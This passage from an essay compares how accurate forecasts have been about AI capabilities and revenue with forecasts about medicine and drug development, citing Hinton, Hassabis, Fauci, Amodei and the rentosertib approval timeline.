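| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
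| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | None yet | None yet |

Most of the measures in the table cover what AI can do on a computer, or how much people use it and pay for it. The exception is AI's effect on the whole economy, which also depends on factories, hospitals and habits. Forecasters correctly expected that effect to be small. None of the measures concerns new medicines or laboratory experiments, so Todd's finding provides little evidence about slow fields.

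Forecasts about medicine have a more mixed record. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as missed. Even in the Swedish mammography trial, at least one radiologist still read each image. The website has settled only five forecasts and picks the most attention-grabbing ones, so its overall score means little.

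In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later, he was aiming for the end of 2026.

The Covid-19 vaccine, by contrast, arrived sooner than forecast. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, a leading American expert on infectious diseases, said that a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. The United States authorised the first one that December, about nine months later. AI had little to do with this, but a slow field can move faster than forecast when institutions make speed a priority.

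These three cases suggest that a forecaster could be right about AI and wrong about medicine, but they are too few to show that forecasts about medicine are usually too optimistic. Underestimating AI also matters less in a slow field, where waiting takes up most of the time.

AI may soon forecast better than people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting founders who said their systems were making large profits on prediction markets. Many questions on these markets are settled within days or months, so developers quickly find out how good their systems are. They would have to wait much longer to learn whether the same systems can predict the results of a ten-year drug project.

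Amodei's forecast cannot be checked yet either. He wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, in which case biology should have made 50 years of progress by 2031 at the earliest. Rentosertib allows an earlier comparison, because its developer plans to get approval in September 2030, almost eleven years after choosing the target. If Amodei is right about how much AI can speed up drug development, some drugs that researchers start work on in 2027 should reach patients at about the same time as rentosertib.
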